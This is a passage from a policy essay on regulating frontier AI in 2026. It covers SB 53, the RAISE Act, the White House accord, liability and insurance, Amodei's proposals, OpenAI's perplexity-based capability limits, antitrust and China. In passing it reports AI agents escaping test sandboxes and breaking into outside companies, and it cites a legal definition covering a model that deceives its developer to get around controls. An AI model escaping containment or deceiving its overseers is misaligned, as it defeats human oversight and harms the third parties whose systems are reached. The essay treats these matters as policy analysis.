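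The main duties in California's SB 53 fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. Each must publish a safety framework and comply with it, so a promise in that framework becomes enforceable. But the developer writes the framework and can weaken a promise by publishing a new version with its reasons for the change. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its existing safety policy, and takes this as a sign that a company will write one document for the law and another "for real".

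SB 53 covers the use of models inside the company. Large developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Developers must also report critical incidents within 15 days, but the definition mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe. It also includes a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Developers probably wouldn't have to report an agent that copied a few hundred rows from a stranger's database.

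New York's legislature first passed a stronger bill that would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final RAISE Act dropped that ban and follows California's approach, though it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

The state penalties are tiny relative to the largest companies' revenue. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. A developer that obeys SB 53 probably does so because compliance costs little and a public lawsuit by California's attorney general would be embarrassing.

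### Federal measures

Congress has not passed a law that sets safety requirements for frontier models. President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI in June 2026, but it did not make testing compulsory. That month, Amodei argued that the government should require tests for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

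In August, the administration met with the large developers and settled on a framework for frontier models, but kept it private. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reported complaints from companies that were not at the meeting. A month later, a group of organisations asked for the framework's release in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), arguing that Congress needed to see it to write a law. Both groups were right to complain, because a secret rule can't reassure the public or help small companies comply.

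The government has also imposed at least one direct restriction. In June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, citing national security concerns it didn't define, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. So officials can already limit who uses a model, quickly and without a new law. But the order restricted foreigners' access and wouldn't have prevented agents from escaping their sandboxes.

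Some federal proposals would limit states' power to regulate AI. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in a database of AI policies, describes a White House plan to override state AI laws without creating a new regulator. The plan was still a proposal in July. If adopted, it could override SB 53 and the RAISE Act, leaving no replacement unless Congress added safety requirements of its own.

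### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" and ordered federal agencies to use it.) Microsoft and Amazon, which also build models, did not sign.

The accord describes four layers of oversight. Each company is to have internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks whether the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator that does the same, and an independent board committee that receives all their reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

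The first layer applies during training as well as after release. In the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), companies promise to keep their models from hacking, or from getting into technical systems in ways nobody intended. This commitment addresses the summer's break-ins more directly than anything in the California or New York laws. It specifies the result but lets each company decide how to achieve it, for example by training offline or monitoring.

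Trump called the accord morally binding and said the companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Duball concluded in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the US would stick with self-regulation. The companies have no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so one could hire a demanding auditor and another a lenient one.

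The September text had no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some in early December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

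These dates make the accord easier to check, since anyone can ask in January whether Meta has hired an auditor, but they probably won't slow anyone down. In the economic model of the race described earlier, Gan finds that developers move as fast under the accord as before, because each still gains just as much by speeding up. The accord's audits could lower the danger by improving safety work. But the accord doesn't include a common limit on research, which in the model would lengthen the dangerous period from 18 months, when developers race, to 69 months.

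### How liability would work

A developer that has to pay for the harm its agents do will count that harm when it chooses its safeguards. Suppose a stronger sandbox costs $20 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $1 billion accident from 4% to 1%. It prevents $30 million of expected harm a year, which is more than it costs, so a developer that always pays for the harm in full will buy it. But if victims recover their losses only half the time, the sandbox saves the developer just $15 million a year, and the developer won't buy it. Liability has the same effect here as the larger loss in the simple game between A and B, which made restricting the better choice for both.

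Victims of AI accidents may recover much less than half of their losses. They first have to know that something happened, and neither of the first two companies Anthropic contacted about its break-ins had noticed. They then have to identify the culprit, which Transluce could not confidently do after the attacks on a Canadian government website. In an ordinary US negligence case, they also have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Laws against hacking generally require intent, and nobody at OpenAI intended to attack Hugging Face.

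The negligence standard becomes more demanding as an industry learns. Before July 2026, a developer could argue that nobody expected an offline test to reach real companies. That argument is much weaker now, and a court can compare a careless company's conduct with published rules, such as Anthropic's for outside testers. A developer that publishes good practices therefore makes it riskier for its rivals to ignore them.

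Amodei wants to keep liability based on fault. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says that obeying an AI safety law shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits, but that liability alone isn't enough. Mowshowitz agrees on both points. Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, a proposal from October 2025, relies much more on the courts. It would leave harm to existing liability law, require developers to disclose their safety practices, and bar several kinds of state AI law for three years.

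Relying on the courts makes sense for accidents that are common, traceable and small enough for the company to pay for, but it works badly for catastrophes. A botnet of the kind Amodei fears, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, could cost more than any developer could pay, especially as the company's shares would probably collapse. Its shareholders wouldn't have to cover the rest. Such a company, which economists call "judgment-proof", would take too little care even if courts worked perfectly, because it can't lose more than it has. Compensation is also no use after a disaster that kills the victims and brings down the courts.

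### Insurance as a private regulator

An insurer that will have to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. It can inspect a developer's test environments before it offers cover, charge less for better containment, and refuse to pay if the developer broke the agreed rules. If it covers $500 million of damage and thinks the yearly chance of a claim is 2%, it has to charge at least $10 million a year. If a second, independent block on internet access halves that chance, the insurer can charge $5 million less, and a developer will install the block if it costs less than that. The insurer could also make the block a condition of the policy.

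Insurance can also make accidents more likely, because a company that won't have to pay for an accident has less reason to avoid one. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, examines when insurers' efforts at prevention outweigh this effect, known as moral hazard.

Trout finds that insurers can do less to improve safety where a product harms its own buyers, because customers and courts already put pressure on the seller. Insurers can do more about catastrophes that harm outsiders, which companies tend to neglect because they couldn't pay for the damage, expect a government rescue, or have optimistic leaders. This fits how developers acted in 2026, when they advertised protection against prompt injection but left gaps in their tests.

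But insurers often fail at prevention. In the cases Trout collects, some set prices too low in order to win market share, failed to coordinate with one another, or pushed their customers towards box-ticking and hiding information. An insurer that required an AI developer to use an expensive sandbox could lose that customer to one that required only a questionnaire. Competition between insurers would then put the same pressure on safety restrictions as competition between developers.

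Trout's solution is a narrow legal requirement to insure against catastrophes, which ordinary policies usually exclude. It would encourage a single specialised insurer to form, ideally a mutual, which is owned by its customers. Developers couldn't use "pure captives", insurance companies owned by the firm they insure, because that would amount to self-insurance. A mutual would also give OpenAI a financial stake in whether Meta's sandboxes work, since both would pay for Meta's accidents. US nuclear operators already have a similar arrangement: if damage from an accident at one reactor exceeds that reactor's insurance, the operators of the others have to contribute.

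Trout argues that the plan also works best when liability doesn't depend on fault or falls on one designated party. Amodei and Trout disagree on this point. Liability without fault would spare victims from having to prove what went wrong inside a secretive company, and the insurer would know in advance who pays. Developers would object that they'd have to pay even when they had done everything right. That seems fair for a company that tests hacking agents in its own data centre, since its neighbours get nothing from the test and can't protect themselves.

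Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in AI insurance but didn't fund the research. Trout still acknowledges in the paper that the best arrangement won't come about without government intervention. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that adequate cover for a catastrophic AI incident may not be available, which supports that view. Insurers need to estimate how often accidents happen and how bad they get, but there is no record of AI catastrophes to work from, and one bad event could bankrupt the insurer.

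### Amodei's five principles

In June 2026, Amodei published an essay on AI policy together with a legislative proposal on testing frontier models. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* notes that the company was asking for binding audits. His November essay goes further, and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out the five principles he wants in a law for frontier developers:

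- Developers would assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and not only at release. They would also report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed companies would test the models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
- Every frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators with access close to an employee's, much as bank supervisors have.
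- A much more capable new model could not help build its successors for the first 60 to 90 days, except in safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
- Developers could not train or deploy models above certain levels of capability unless their safety had improved to match. An agency would set the levels, and Amodei suggests no numbers.

The first three would help officials and outsiders find out what a developer is doing, and the second would also let them stop it. The fourth is the most definite restriction, and it would apply to every US frontier developer. In *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, Gupta quotes Amodei comparing the wait to a "control rod", the part of a nuclear reactor that stops the reaction from running out of control.

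The bill would require a wait four to six times as long as the 14 days Anthropic has imposed on itself. The simple game predicts a longer wait when it is compulsory, because nobody falls behind if everyone has to wait. Gould and Bostock estimated that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by only 126 days, so even the bill's compulsory wait would delay it by months rather than years.

Legislators would have to decide which models count as much more capable. If the threshold were a 10% improvement on some test, a developer could release two models in a row that each improve by 6% and never have to wait. Measuring improvement from the last model that completed the wait would prevent this.

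Some critics want much more. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to permanently ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Mowshowitz supports most of Amodei's list but doubts that the risk reports and tests would have "teeth". A company could write a report that satisfied the rule and revealed nothing. The power to block a training run partly addresses this, provided the regulator is willing to use it against a company worth more than a trillion dollars.

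### OpenAI's capability limits

OpenAI published its own plan on the same day as Amodei's essay. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, want developers to agree on how far AI may exceed human abilities and to show adequate safeguards before each increase in capability. Common standards would keep careful developers from losing out to careless ones, and the limits could rise as safety methods improve.

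The suggested yardstick came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had proposed it about a week earlier (Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). It is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model reads a passage one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. If the tokens that actually came next had probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>n</sub>, then

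perplexity = (*p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × … × *p*<sub>n</sub>)<sup>−1/*n*</sup>

If a model gives each of four correct tokens a probability of 1/4, the product is 1/256 and the perplexity is 4. This is the same uncertainty as choosing between four equally likely options each time. Better models have lower perplexity, so a cap on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ and has published its own figures even though they are commercially sensitive. It would also use other tests, and it wants the first threshold to focus on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing.

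Developers can measure perplexity on any text with little compute, and models don't reach a perfect score on it as they can on ordinary benchmarks. But developers would have to agree on how to calculate it. Suppose one model splits a passage into four tokens and has a perplexity of 4. A second model that splits the passage into eight shorter tokens and assigns the whole passage the same probability has a perplexity of 2, though it predicts the text no better. Calculating perplexity per character instead of per token removes this difference.

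Other problems are harder to solve. Perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, and a developer could evade a limit by deliberately making its model predict the test passages badly. A limit could also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model far better at programming or hacking without making it better at predicting text.

The push towards reinforcement learning is the most serious problem, because much of the containment trouble in 2026 arose during reinforcement learning or in tests of the same skills. A limit that moved effort from pretraining into reinforcement learning could make sandboxes more important without improving them. Perplexity could still be one useful measure among several, especially for spotting a large jump in pretraining.

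### When rivals agree to slow down

An agreement between competitors to hold back their products also resembles the conduct competition law is meant to prevent. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed not to sell models above a certain capability, customers would get worse products than if the companies had competed. A US court could treat the deal as an agreement to restrict output, which can lead to criminal charges and lawsuits for three times the damage.

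Good intentions are a poor defence against an antitrust claim. In 1978, a society of engineers told the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. The court refused to consider whether competition itself was dangerous, and said that was a matter for Congress. White House approval doesn't give immunity either, so the accord's regular meetings on safety standards carry some risk if the companies start discussing release dates. Even if federal prosecutors didn't bring a case, customers and state attorneys general could still sue.

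Some forms of cooperation carry much less legal risk than others. Felstead lists several, including testing one another's models, sharing incident reports, pooling computing power for safety research, setting technical standards, and pausing development when a model crosses an agreed threshold. Sharing an incident report gives a rival little reason to compete less, but a joint pause directly delays products, so it needs legal protection most.

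Felstead argues that fear of an investigation can deter companies even from cooperation that is probably legal. In 2024, US regulators withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Anthropic asked the government that year to explain what safety coordination it would allow.

Felstead proposes two kinds of remedy. Congress could pass a law modelled on existing protections for information sharing and joint research, with a safe harbour (a defined set of activities that companies can carry out without fear of being sued). Regulators could also issue guidance under their existing powers. Guidance is quicker, but it doesn't bind private plaintiffs. The existing law on joint research reduces damages for companies that notify the government of a project, and requires courts to weigh the project's benefits. It suits shared safety experiments better than a joint promise to build nothing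 new for six months.

A safe harbour would have to be narrow, since companies that can legally meet to discuss delays might also discuss prices or how to keep newcomers out. It could protect discussions of safety thresholds and incidents but not of prices or customers, and require a government observer at meetings.

Compulsory rules avoid most of the antitrust problem. If Congress orders every developer to wait 60 days, the companies haven't made an agreement with each other, and antitrust law generally lets them lobby together for such a rule. Amodei's mandatory wait would therefore carry less legal risk than OpenAI's agreed limits would without an exemption.

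### Incumbents and regulators

*Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports criticism of Amodei's November essay by Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video startup Argil, who says rules written for companies with many lawyers let those companies "close the club behind them". Some evidence supports his criticism. The largest developers helped shape the August framework, which smaller ones couldn't read, and Amodei's company would be among the best prepared for his own rules.

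The usual reply is that the rules exempt small companies. SB 53 puts its main duties on developers with over $500 million in revenue, and Amodei would also exempt smaller firms. These exemptions protect a startup building video tools, but they are less help to one that wants to train a frontier model, because it would face the full cost of compliance just as it became a serious competitor. In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard raises spending on safety, but a strict one cuts profits and can drive a supplier out of the market.

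However, losing a competitor may also have safety benefits. Gan finds that each developer races harder when there are more of them, and that the total risk rises in the cases he calculates. A rule that discouraged a fourth frontier company from entering the market could therefore lower the chance of catastrophe, while raising prices and concentrating power, neither of which his model includes. Publishing the rules and basing them on capability rather than on who is already in the market would reduce the unfairness while keeping the safety benefit.

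Le Pogam also complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but doesn't discuss aligning the officials who would control it. Officials can be mistaken, hired away by the industry or used against a president's enemies. The Commerce Department's unexplained order to Anthropic shows how much power they already have. An agency that can halt a training run should have to publish its reasons and defend them in court.

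Amodei's answer is to make federal law a minimum that states can exceed. This protects the public from a federal regulator that is too lenient, but not from one that is too harsh or mistaken. But the developers' own judgment also failed repeatedly in 2026. They missed their agents' break-ins for weeks or months, and an outside regulator would have had less reason to assume that a sandbox was working.

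### China and open models

A US law can't make a Chinese developer wait. Amodei estimates that the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day rule would cause about four months of delay in total, which would use up two thirds of a six-month lead if Chinese progress didn't slow as well. It probably would slow somewhat, because Chinese developers learn from American releases. Amodei also favours tightening controls on chip exports and on Chinese access to foreign data centres to protect the lead.

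This objection is much weaker against containment rules. Requiring OpenAI to test its sandboxes before each evaluation might delay a model by days, and China gains nothing when an American agent breaks into Hugging Face. A country could reasonably adopt strict rules on sandboxes, monitoring and incident reports immediately while still hesitating over a long pause.

Open models are harder to regulate because no regulator can recall weights that people have already downloaded. Any restriction would have to come before publication, or apply to the cloud companies that run the model for others. The EU AI Act applies to open models with systemic risk, so their developers have to assess them before release in Europe.

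Gan argues on the other side that if every developer published its findings immediately, no one could get ahead, so no one would gain by rushing. In his model, developers then slow down to the same pace as under a common rule. Actual open releases fall far short of this because they come late, leave out much of the research and also help foreign rivals. They remove part of the reward for racing, but the developer can no longer enforce restrictions on the model once it is released.
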